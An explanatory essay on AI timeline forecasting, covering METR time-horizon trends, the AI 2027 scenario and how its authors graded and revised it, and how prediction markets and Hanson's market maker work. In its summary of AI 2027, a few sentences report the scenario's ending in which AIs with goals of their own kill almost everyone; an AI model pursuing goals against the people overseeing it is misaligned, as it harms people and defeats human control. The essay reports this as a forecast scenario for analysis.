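Kokotajlo and Lifland changed both inputs in early 2026. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo had thought an AI would need an 80% horizon of three years to replace an AI company's software engineers, but he cut this to one year after seeing what Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 could do. He also cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, while Lifland cut his to 4.5. In the table, Kokotajlo's two changes together bring the date forward from April 2031 to June 2029. The medians from their full model, which has other inputs, also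 moved earlier.

The target horizon is largely a matter of judgement. Alexander doubts that human-level AI needs a horizon of years, since most projects take less than a year or can be split into parts that do. He notes that employees join and leave AI companies all the time, and that several people in turn, each staying a few months, can still finish a long project.

Errors in the starting horizon have a fairly small effect on the forecast date. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with more realistic uncertainty about how long people take. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. A factor of 2.3 is about 1.2 doublings, which moves the date by about five months if each doubling takes 4 months. The analysis could not test whether METR had hired stronger people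 for the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time.

*WeirdML Time Horizons* uses a separate benchmark and estimates a doubling time of 4.8 months, fairly close to METR's. However, it gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 38 hours, while METR's estimate was about 12 hours.

The larger difficulty is that forecasters have to extend the line far beyond the data. In January 2026, METR (2026) had 228 tasks, of which 31 took people eight hours or more, and it had measured human times for only five of those. METR warned in May that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and a working year is 125 times that long.

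### Is the trend exponential, or faster?

The doubling time stays constant on an exponential trend. METR compared several curves for models released between 2019 and March 2025, and found that an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity on a particular date. It also rejected an S-shaped curve, because the data showed no slowdown and so gave almost no information about the level at which the curve might flatten.

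Since then the doubling time has shortened. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put it at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. METR's estimate for the period since 2023 fell from 165 days to about 131 when it switched to a larger set of tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or 110 days, by November 2026.

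People who extended the long-run trend guessed too low. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast that the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40. The long-run trend alone implied less than 20. She later reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026) that Claude Opus 4.6 was already at about 12 hours, though the true figure could have been anywhere from 5 to 66. By November OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, which is near the top of the range she forecast in January.

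The trend may have sped up once, around 2024, when developers began training models to reason at length before answering, and been exponential since. Or the doublings may keep getting shorter. Growing from 3 hours to 2,000 takes the horizon a little over nine doublings, which is about 38 months if each one takes 4 months. If the first takes 4 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the total is about 25 months, and the horizon would become infinite after 40 months because infinitely many doublings would fit into that time. If each doubling instead takes 10% longer than the last, the horizon reaches 2,000 hours in about 58 months.

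The best argument for acceleration is that AI now helps build its successors. In November 2026 METR assessed Anthropic's research and estimated that AI capabilities were advancing at about twice their rate from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the increase to AI (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Others argue that going from long tasks to longer ones may require few new skills. Someone who can manage a four-month project can probably manage an eight-month one, but someone who can only follow a two-minute instruction may lack the planning needed for a four-hour job.

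Some evidence also counts against the steeper curves. After GPT-5 came out in August 2025, a LessWrong commenter noted that one faster-than-exponential curve projected an 80% horizon of 4 hours by the end of the year, while GPT-5's was 25 minutes. *METR time horizons now 10x year* attributes part of the recent speed to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Developers could increase spending on it quickly because it started low. The post predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, when reinforcement learning takes up a large share of computing budgets.

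Doublings in time horizon may also represent unequal amounts of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. An AI therefore needs much less improvement to raise its time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A forecaster who treats every doubling as an equal step may mistake rapid gains in the 2-to-30-minute range for faster progress.

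### What a time horizon leaves out

METR notes that its tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and answers that a computer can mark, while most jobs depend on earlier conversations, familiarity with a project and other people's opinions. A two-hour METR task is therefore closer to two hours of work for a new employee or freelancer than for an experienced colleague. AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of running automatic tests.

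METR added open-ended work to its tests in November 2026, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's staff to score, and the staff judged none of them useful. In another, the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Epoch AI had a similar result when it tried six leading models on its own staff's work. None met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

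AI companies have begun to publish horizons for their own everyday work, and these are much shorter than METR's. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared them with METR horizons for the same models, which he estimated from the models' scores on other benchmarks. At 80% success, the estimated METR horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of the gap may come from how the companies collect the data. For example, if a tenth of employees' requests are impossible for anyone, an AI has to succeed on almost nine in ten of the others to reach 80%.

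A constant gap would delay the forecast without changing the doubling time. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so at 4 months each, AI would reach a given horizon on OpenAI's real work about 20 months after reaching it on METR's tasks. But Naam found that the gap widened between June and October 2026. If it keeps widening, the doubling time is longer for real work than for benchmarks, and the delay will grow with every doubling.

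## How did the AI 2027 scenario fare as a forecast?

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario published by the AI Futures Project on 3 April 2025, describes events from the middle of that year in periods of a few months. It gives figures along the way for benchmark scores, revenue, computing power and the speed of AI research, so readers could start comparing it with events within months. A forecast that only gives a date for one milestone offers little to check until that date arrives.

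The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional company that leads the AI field. By early 2026, its AI systems speed up its software research by 50%. In early 2027, they come close to fully automating coding, and China steals the company's best model. The AIs then do the research that produces better AIs, and within about a year they far outdo the best people at every intellectual task. Forecasters call the period from automated coding to superintelligence the takeoff.

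A committee of company and government people then votes on whether to slow down. In one ending, the race continues, and AIs with goals of their own kill almost everyone in 2030. In the other, OpenBrain slows down a little and switches to a safer kind of AI, and people survive. The authors thought the first ending was more likely. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Lifland said they added the second partly to avoid seeming more certain than they were.

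### Why 2027?

Lifland wrote the first draft in early 2024. The team wrote the scenario one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped it and started over. They ran about 25 tabletop exercises, a kind of war game, and got comments from more than 100 people. Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging.

When the team began writing, 2027 was Kokotajlo's median date for AGI. His median had moved later by publication, but shifting the story by a year or two would have required a lot of rewriting, and most of the team still saw 2027 as one of the most likely single years. In November 2025 they added a note to the website explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later.

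The most likely year for AGI can easily differ from the median year. Suppose a forecaster puts 10% on AGI arriving before 2027, 20% on 2027, 15% on 2028 and 10% on 2029, and spreads the other 45% over the decades after that. The most likely single year is 2027, but the chance of AGI by the end of that year is only 30%, and the median falls in 2029. AI timelines often have this shape because AGI could arrive decades from now but can't arrive in the past. The title "AI 2027" made it easy to mistake the most likely year for the median.

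AI 2027 would have been unrealistic if it had included only the most likely event at every step. On the AXRP podcast, Lifland gave the example of an extraordinary event with a 3% chance of happening in any given month. In each month the most likely outcome is that nothing happens, but over two years the chance of at least one such event is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52%. The authors tried to leave room for surprises, and Lifland thinks they should probably have included more. Many of the scenario's details are unlikely on their own. Lifland recalled giving a probability of perhaps 10% or 20% to the particular goals that the AIs develop in the story. When Kokotajlo and Lifland announced the scenario on the EA Forum, they hoped that it would "rhyme with reality".

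### Grading by pace

The scenario's writers grade it by how fast the world is moving through the story. A pace of 1 means that a measure is on schedule, and 0.5 means that it is moving half as fast as they wrote. They use pace because a story this detailed will get many dates wrong, and a list of right and wrong answers would not help anyone adjust their timelines.

OpenAI was worth $300 billion when *AI 2027* came out. The scenario had the leading company reaching $500 billion about two months later, in June 2025. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, after about six months, so its valuation grew at roughly a third of the predicted pace.

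The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) combined 15 measures and found that overall progress was about 65% as fast as the scenario had predicted. Some measures were far from that average.

| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, up from 72% | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue in 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
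| Leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

The scenario's grade on time horizons depends on which prediction is used. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the authors' model in which superhuman coding arrives in March 2027. It was 0.66 times as fast as in the graph published with the scenario, but an error had made that graph's curve too steep. A strict grader would use the published graph, since that is what readers saw.

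The measure furthest behind was uplift, the amount by which AI speeds up AI research. The forecasters had lowered their estimate of uplift in early 2025, so their estimate for the end of the year was about the same as their original figure for the start of the story. METR had also run a randomised trial in which open-source developers took longer to complete their tasks when they could use the AI tools of early 2025. One reader pointed out that the takeoff depends heavily on uplift, and that the data on it are very poor.

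The scenario's takeoff begins around the start of 2027, 21 months after publication, and ends in December 2027. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the authors calculated, those 21 months become about 32, so the takeoff would begin at the end of 2027 and end around mid-2029. They expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly in later years, and after adjusting for that, they estimated that the takeoff would begin in mid-2028 and end in mid-2030.

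The overall figure also depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule. Taken individually, the 15 have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The authors grouped the predictions by subject before averaging because they were much less sure of what a given amount of computing power would achieve than of how much there would be. This gave between 58% and 66%. An update in July raised the estimate to about 75%, and in August the authors gave a range of 70% to 90%.

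### Can the authors grade themselves?

The AI 2027 forecasters graded their own predictions, and people who do this can favour themselves without meaning to. In February the forecasters chose the averaging method that gave the lower grade. The August grading is harder to judge because they dropped both the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which had gone badly, and the computing predictions for late 2025, which had mostly gone well.

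The worst miss in August was a survey measure of how much the public cares about AI. The forecasters wondered whether they should have picked another measure, since AI seemed to them much more prominent than a year earlier. A reader objected that people who work on AI mostly hear from others who care about it, so the survey deserved more trust than their impression. One of the forecasters agreed that readers with no other information should trust the survey. Another argument was that the measure should be left out of the pace estimate because public interest doesn't make AI advance faster or slower. Leaving it out would have improved the grade.

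The written parts of the story leave even more room for judgement. The authors counted most of them as on schedule, including clumsy AI assistants that few people used. They admitted that the race between companies was closer than they had imagined, with the leader at most two months ahead instead of three to nine. A reader asked how they could grade that without naming the leader. In the story, China merges its AI projects into one national effort in mid-2026, and by August the authors accepted that this had not happened.

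Outsiders have reached broadly similar results. *Checking in on AI-2027*, from autumn 2025, concluded that essentially everything the scenario placed in August had happened by the end of September. Five months of the scenario had taken about six months, though the predictions for those months were the easiest.

A reader in Hamburg with no connection to the authors has split AI 2027 into 53 predictions and uses AI agents to gather evidence on each. On a 2026 scorecard, 14 were confirmed, 3 were ahead of schedule, 10 were on track and 4 were behind. The other 22 were only beginning to appear or were too early to test. So 27 were holding up, about half of the total and 87% of the 31 with a verdict. The reader nevertheless wrote that most predictions about capabilities were running late, which suggests that "on track" was a lenient label.

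The same tracker found that dangers were arriving before the general capabilities expected to produce them. Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws by itself, about a year before an AI in the scenario can do the same.

Second Thoughts, a blog about AI, gave a less favourable assessment. It noted that, by the authors' own estimate, the speed-up of research was only 17% of the prediction. It argued that the 65% came mostly from benchmark scores and data centre construction, which are not directly related to what AI can do in the real world. It granted that revenue stood at 80% of the prediction, and one of the authors replied that revenue had since passed it. That is a reasonable answer about usefulness, since customers pay for work that helps them, but it doesn't address the complaint about research speed, which drives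 the story from 2027 on.

### titotal's critique

In June 2025 a physicist who writes on the forums as titotal published a long critique of the scenario's timeline model. The model forecast when a "superhuman coder" would arrive. AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast* defined this as an AI that could do the coding work of an AI company's best engineer 30 times as fast. One of the model's two methods extended METR's time horizons and gave 45% weight to a curve that grows faster than an exponential.

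titotal objected that many different curves fit the same few years of data, and that the model matched the past badly when run backwards. In physics, titotal wrote, a model needs either a strong theoretical basis or a successful test against data before anyone relies on it for decisions, and this one had neither.

*Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, by the AI Futures Project, acknowledges several mistakes. One was a bug in the code for how AI speeds up research, and fixing it pushed the median forecast nine months later. The AI Futures Project paid $500 each to titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson. Together, the corrections moved the median of the time-horizon method, with Lifland's settings, from August 2027 to November 2029. The estimated chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

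A shift of 27 months is large for a model meant to show why 2027 was plausible. Yet the story didn't change, because its date had never come from the model. Lifland told AXRP that the timeline forecast was done late and mainly explained the authors' reasoning. So titotal's critique damages the scenario less than the model, but the model also gave the scenario less independent support than a reader in April 2025 might have assumed.

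The authors continued to defend faster-than-exponential growth, and said they should have given it more weight than 45%. They argued that an AI better than people at everything would succeed at tasks of any length, so its time horizon would be infinite. A horizon that doubles at regular intervals never becomes infinite, so the doublings must speed up before AI reaches that level. The argument works only if a task's length means the time people take to do it, not a fixed measure of difficulty. Even then, it doesn't show that the speed-up will begin soon, which is what matters for 2027.

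titotal refused to offer a rival model, on the grounds that precise yearly forecasts breed overconfidence, and recommended plans that work under extreme uncertainty. Lifland replied that the phrase is too vague to act on, and gave the example of someone deciding whether to go to law school. If extreme uncertainty means an equal chance of AGI in each of the next 1,000 years, the chance during a three-year course is 0.3%, and the student can ignore it. Someone who gives even a little weight to what AI companies' staff expect might say 10%. This is a good argument for stating a probability. It is a weaker argument for a complicated model, since a person can arrive at 10% by rough judgement.

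### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the authors replaced the old model with the AI Futures Model. Its main milestone is the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This is similar to the superhuman coder but somewhat easier to reach. The new model put full coding automation three to five years later than the old one, mainly because they now assumed that AI would speed up research less before then.

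The range of dates also had a long tail toward later dates. According to a comment thread on the AI Futures Project blog, computing power and research staff are likely to grow more slowly in later years, so if automation is late, it is likely to be very late. At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was late 2029, and Lifland's was early 2032.

In April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median to mid-2028 and Lifland moved his to mid-2030, mainly because time horizons were growing faster. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was also earning more than $2.5 billion a year by February, nine months after its release, and stretching the *AI 2027* calendar by the February grade gave an Automated Coder in 2028.

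The authors were never happy with time horizons as the main input, because nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder would need. In August they added two other ways to estimate the date. The one they trust most uses the speed-up that AI gives to programmers. A speed-up of 1 means no help at all, so they assume that the speed-up minus 1 doubles at regular intervals:

months to wait = doubling time × log₂((target − 1) / (today's speed-up − 1))

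Kokotajlo estimated today's speed-up at 2, the doubling time at 5 months and the target at 20. That gives 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, which puts the Automated Coder in about May 2028. The date depends heavily on the starting speed-up. A METR study had found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic staff had reported a speed-up of 4 in an internal survey. Starting from 1.2 instead of 2 moves the date to about May 2029.

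The other new method extrapolates revenue. The authors found that the leading company's annualised revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. They then guessed how much revenue an Automated Coder would bring. Revenue is easy to measure, but it also depends on prices and on how much computing power a company sets aside for customers.

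All three methods gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date, which he took as some reason for more confidence. But he had chosen the settings for all three himself, and the authors acknowledged that they might unconsciously have picked values that confirmed their existing beliefs.

### November 2026

The next revision came within three months, mainly because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the source of the estimate that Anthropic's AI was improving at about twice its earlier rate. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks on the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

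Five days later, on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. (Treating 80% of a doubling as 2 to the power 0.8 gives about the same figure.) This is a much bigger effect than making each employee 1.7 times as productive, because research also needs computing power, which faster employees don't create. They calculated that this speedup put reality five months ahead of *AI 2027* on the measure that had been furthest behind in February.

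The authors' own model had not predicted this speed-up. In Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November had less than a 4% chance. All the authors now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. They define this as roughly the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had put the chance of reaching that point before 2029 at 50%. The authors also put the chance that AI could automate all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

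They checked the new date by several methods. "Research taste" here means judgement about which experiments are worth running.

| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rise in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that employees report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
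| Extend the speed-up gained per point of the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the AI Futures Model runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The agreement among these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them use the same few months of data about one company. The last method is the least reliable, because it keeps a small minority of runs from a model that had just failed to predict the result, and relies on their forecasts of what comes next. When the runs also had to match a smaller speed-up in May, the date moved later.

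The revision also depends on how reliable METR's estimate is. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. If AI caused 80% of an acceleration of 1.4, AI alone would account for an acceleration of about 1.3. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt had expected between 1.15 and 1.3 for the year, so that figure would have surprised him very little.

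METR has some independence. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR takes no payment for its work, although AI companies give it access to their models. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the strongest part of the case. METR also said that much of that evidence had several plausible readings.

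Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed that timelines should be shorter but put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He worried that some people were now overreacting and treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome.

### Instability or proper updating?

Between April 2025 and November 2026, the AI 2027 team moved its dates later by several years and then earlier three times. Frequent revisions don't by themselves show that the forecasts carry little information, because forecasts should change with the evidence. A good forecaster avoids predictable revisions, since anyone who expects to hold an earlier date next month should hold it now.

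By that standard the record is ambiguous. All three revisions in 2026 moved to earlier dates, but if each were equally likely to go either way, all three would go the same way a quarter of the time. Mowshowitz thinks the November change was foreseeable. Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing this sort of speed-up for months, and six weeks before METR's report, the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 had put it at 1.5 or more. But forecasters had some reason to discount companies' claims about their own products, and METR's staff had not expected much acceleration either.

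The 4% chance given to the November result counts against the model more than the number of revisions does. If a rival model had given that result a 40% chance, someone who had trusted both models equally should now favour the rival by more than ten to one, provided METR's estimate is right. The forecasters accepted that their model had gone wrong and looked for the cause, but reached no firm conclusion.

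The revisions are also hard to score against one another because the milestone changed from a superhuman coder to an Automated Coder and then to a Superhuman AI Researcher. Until August, the authors had not agreed whether their dates allowed for a deliberate slowdown. They then settled on forecasting what would happen if AI advanced as fast as technically feasible. Dario Amodei called for a slower pace in September, and the authors want a pause. If one happens, nobody will be able to tell whether their 2027 date was right.

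The next figures in AI 2027 can be checked at the end of 2026. By then, in the scenario, AI makes software research 1.9 times as fast, and a leading company has $55 billion in annualised revenue and a valuation of $2.5 trillion. The scenario's original timeline model also implies an 80% time horizon of about three working weeks by that date. In November the best model's horizon was about one working week, measured at the less demanding 50% success rate.

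## What do prediction markets do differently?

The AI Futures Project chooses the dates in its own forecasts. People who disagree can publish a critique, as titotal did, but they can't change the forecast themselves. In a prediction market, anyone who thinks the current figure is wrong can move it by betting money, and on average they lose money if they move it the wrong way.

### How a price comes to express a probability

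The usual contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Suppose a contract on the favourite in an election costs 80 cents. Somebody else pays the other 20 cents for the opposite contract, and whoever is right collects the dollar. Either buyer can sell before the result is known. In an example from Fortune, the favourite suffers a scandal, the contract drops to 40 cents, and its owner can sell at a loss or keep it until the votes are counted.

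Buying at 80 cents makes money on average only if the event is more than 80% likely. Someone who thinks it is 90% likely therefore has a reason to buy, which pushes the price up, while someone who thinks it is 70% likely has a reason to buy the opposite contract, which pushes the price down.

The market price depends on how much money traders bring as well as on what they believe. Suppose one trader thinks an event is 60% likely and another thinks 20%, and both choose their stakes to maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth, a common rule that keeps them from betting everything. If each has $100, the price is 40 cents. If the first trader has $300 instead, it is 50 cents. Under this rule, the price is the average belief weighted by wealth. Crane and Strumpf (2026), in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, use a similar money-weighted average as their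 benchmark.

Crane and Strumpf studied Kalshi, an American exchange for such contracts, in the month before the 2024 presidential election. Its election traders were 86% men, and half were under 30. Critics had argued that such a group would bet on the candidate it liked. People who made only one trade may have done so, since they put 73% of their money on Kamala Harris. But traders with more than 100 trades accounted for 93% of the volume, and the direction of their bets was unrelated to how their home areas voted.

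Very low prices are less reliable. The economists Constantin Bürgi, Wanying Deng and Karl Whelan examined over 300,000 Kalshi contracts and found that buyers who paid 10 cents or less lost more than 60% of their money on average. At that rate, an event priced at 5 cents happens less than 2% of the time.

### Paying people to be right

Hanson argued for rewarding people who are right over people who are popular, and gave the example of Piers Corbyn, a London astrophysicist who could not interest academic meteorologists in his theory of long-term weather cycles. In June 1988 Corbyn began betting on the weather against the bookmaker William Hill, whose odds came from the British weather service. Over six months he made about 25 bets a month and won 80% of them. William Hill adjusted its odds after these losses, while the weather service refused to make even a token bet. Corbyn's results showed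 that the odds were wrong, but not that his theory was the reason he beat them.

Hanson also imagined paying for research this way. A science foundation wants to know the mass of the neutrino, a subatomic particle. Instead of choosing a team, it spends millions subsidising a betting market on the question, so that researchers can earn money by being right and convincing others. The market price implies a 4% chance that the mass is above a certain threshold. A lab spends about $300,000 on a measurement and finds that the chance is at most 0.1%. It keeps the result secret while it bets against a high mass, which moves the price to 2.5%. Then it publishes, persuades other scientists, and starts selling its bets when the price reaches 0.7%, for a gain of $400,000.

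However, the lab would have to put roughly $15 million at stake to earn $400,000. At those prices it gains about 2.6 cents per contract, so it would need more than 15 million contracts.

### Hanson's market maker

Stock exchanges match each buyer with a seller. This works badly for an obscure question, because the only trader who knows something about it may find nobody to trade with. *Designing Markets for Prediction* (Chen and Pennock, 2010) adds that someone who offers to take the other side of a bet may know something the trader doesn't, so a cautious trader should refuse, and if everyone is cautious nobody trades.

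Hanson's solution was a program that always offers to trade and can lose only a limited amount. *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) describes a market where anyone can replace the current probability with their own. When the question settles, each person receives the log score of their own probability and pays the log score of the one they replaced. Each person's payment covers what the previous person receives, so the sponsor pays only the difference between the last probability's score and the first's.

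Traders don't have to think about scores, because buying and selling shares gives the same result. Each share pays $1 if its outcome happens. The program keeps a running total of what traders have paid:

C = b · ln(Σ exp(qᵢ/b))

Here qᵢ is the number of shares in outcome i that traders hold, and b is a constant that the sponsor chooses. A trade costs the difference between C after it and C before it. The price of outcome i is

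pᵢ = exp(qᵢ/b) / Σ exp(qⱼ/b)

Take a yes/no market with b = 100 and no shares sold. Both prices are 50%, and C is 100 × ln 2, or 69.3. A trader wants to move yes to 70%:

1. The price formula requires exp(q/100) to equal 7/3, so the trader buys 100 × ln(7/3), or about 85 shares.
2. C rises to 100 × ln(7/3 + 1), or 120.4, so the shares cost about 51.
3. If the answer is yes, the shares pay about 85, and the profit is about 34. This equals 100 × ln(0.7/0.5), which is 100 times the improvement in the log score.
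4. If the answer is no, the trader loses the 51, which equals 100 × ln(0.5/0.3).

Because the log score is proper, a trader maximizes their expected profit by moving the price to the probability they believe. The possible moves from 50% compare as follows for a trader who believes 70%.

| New price | Profit if yes | Loss if no | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 18.2 | 22.3 | 6.1 |
| 70% | 33.6 | 51.1 | 8.2 |
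| 80% | 47.0 | 91.6 | 5.4 |

If another trader then moves the price from 70% to 90% and the answer is yes, that trader makes 25.1. The sponsor has paid out 58.8 in total, the same as if one person had moved the price from 50% to 90%. The sponsor can't lose more than 69.3, however many people trade.

Choosing b is harder than the arithmetic. With b = 10, the first trade costs about 5 and earns at most 3.4, too little to justify much research, and even a small purchase moves the price sharply. With a very large b, the price barely moves. Chen and Pennock describe setting b as more art than science. A LessWrong post, *LMSR subsidy parameter is the price of information*, suggests treating b as a measure of the question's importance. It adds that the sponsor pays for information that everyone else can read for free, which may help explain why few people sponsor markets.

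The rule rewards honesty only from people who trade once. Someone who can trade again may profit by pushing the price the wrong way, waiting for others to follow, and then correcting the price.

Hanson's design suits science and technology, where there are many questions and few people who know about each. *Bayes Net Based Combinatorial Prediction Markets* describes such a market, SciCast, which Hanson, Twardy and colleagues planned in 2013 with money from IARPA. They expected about 3,000 users a month and 1,000 claims at a time.

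### Manifold, Polymarket, Kalshi and Metaculus

Manifold's automated market maker uses a different formula from Hanson's. Polymarket, which opened in 2020 and takes cryptocurrency, also had an automated market maker until 2022. It now matches buyers with sellers, as Kalshi does. Unlike these three sites, Metaculus is not a market.

| Platform | Who takes part | Who writes the questions | What accuracy earns |
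|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold | Anyone, with play money | Any user | More play money |
| Polymarket | Traders who pay in cryptocurrency | The company | Real money |
| Kalshi | Traders on an exchange that US federal law regulates | The company | Real money |
| Metaculus | Anyone, with no stake | Users, subject to review | Points, reputation and small prizes |

On Metaculus, two people who disagree can both leave their forecasts in place at no cost, and neither can give a forecast more weight by being more confident in it. On Manifold, one rich user can set the price of a market with little trading. Metaculus prizes are also very small compared with what a good trader can earn on Kalshi. The average award was less than $10 a person for the currency questions Lehmann studied, most of which came from a contest with 64 questions and a $2,500 prize pool.

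Markets should react to news faster if enough traders are watching, because the first person to trade on the news makes the most money. But *Predictive Performance on Metaculus vs Manifold Markets*, an earlier comparison of the two sites, found that Metaculus tended to update faster. One commenter suggested that this was because more people were revising their forecasts on Metaculus than on Manifold for those questions.

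The platforms also settle questions differently. Kalshi's staff decide, and can be very literal. After the 2025 Oscars, Kalshi paid out on the first audience figure in the *New York Times*, even though the paper published a higher one the next day. Polymarket leaves disputes to owners of a cryptocurrency called UMA, who vote by staking their coins. Voters on the losing side forfeit their stakes to the winners, so voters try to side with the majority, which usually means voting for the correct answer.

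Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, from January 2026, found one case where the UMA vote really failed. In March 2025, traders who had bet on a minerals deal between Ukraine and the United States pushed for a yes vote while Polymarket's staff were out of the office. An employee objected with two minutes left, too late to change the result, and the company then reversed its position.

### Why markets struggle with distant technology

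At 4% interest, about 68 cents in a savings account grows to $1 in ten years (1/1.04¹⁰ ≈ 0.676). Even a trader who is certain that the answer will be yes should therefore pay no more than about 68 cents for a $1 contract that settles in ten years.

The same limit applies to the no contract. A trader who is certain the event won't happen will pay at most 68 cents for it, so they won't push the price of yes below 32 cents. A ten-year question can therefore trade at 30 cents even if everyone is sure the event won't happen. If everyone thinks the event is 70% likely, the price of yes can be anywhere between 47 and 80 cents without giving anyone a reason to trade.

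Paying interest on positions would fix this. As CommerceNet notes, the operator holds the traders' money until a question settles and can invest it. If the operator passes the return on to traders instead of keeping it, a ten-year contract earns as much as a savings account, and a trader who is certain of the outcome can pay almost a dollar for it.

Loans also free up traders' money. Hanson (2003), in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, wanted to let traders use earlier bets as collateral for later ones. Suppose a trader owns a contract that pays $1 if AI reaches a milestone by 2035, and wants to sell one that pays $1 if AI reaches it by 2030. If the milestone arrives by 2030, the first contract pays the dollar they owe on the second, so they shouldn't have to deposit another. Lending against an ordinary bet is riskier, because the platform may not get its money back if the bet loses.

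Subsidies help less when the question is distant. In the example with b = 100, the trader who believed 70% staked 51.1 and expected to gain 8.2, a return of 16%. That is excellent for a month, but over ten years it comes to only about 1.5% a year, less than the savings account pays. Doubling b doubles both the stake and the expected gain, so the return stays the same. A larger subsidy can pay for research, but on a distant question the market also needs to pay interest on positions.

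Some contracts on AI would pay out when money matters less, and interest doesn't solve this problem. Suppose a trader thinks it is 50% likely that AI will transform the economy by a certain date, and that a dollar would then be worth a tenth as much to them because everything would be cheap. If they buy a $1 contract at price P, they gain 1 − P of these less useful dollars if the change happens and lose P ordinary dollars if it doesn't, so they break even at about 9 cents. A trader who also thinks the change is 50% likely, but expects to lose their job and so to need each dollar twice as much, breaks even at about 67 cents.

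Nobody would be left to collect on a contract that pays out if AI kills everyone, so its price should stay close to zero whatever traders believe. Caplan avoided this in his bet with Yudkowsky by paying in advance, but an exchange can't easily do that for thousands of strangers. Metaculus can ask about extinction, or about 2050, without these distortions because its forecasters give up no money while they wait, but they also have little to gain from being right so far in the future.

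### Are markets more accurate?

Crane and Strumpf compared prediction markets with poll-based forecasting models for the 2024 presidential race. They averaged each forecaster's daily Brier scores over the same period. Four markets without limits on bet size, including Kalshi and Polymarket, scored between 0.166 and 0.185. The three models scored between 0.241 and 0.252, about the same as always forecasting 50%.

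The result is weak evidence for the markets, because the national race was one event. Those scores correspond to giving Donald Trump roughly a 58% chance in the markets and 50% in the models. Someone who had trusted both equally should now favour the markets by only about 1.2 to 1. Kalshi also beat the models in all seven battleground states, but Trump won all of them, so they hardly count as seven separate tests. Its lead over two models in 19 Senate races is better evidence.

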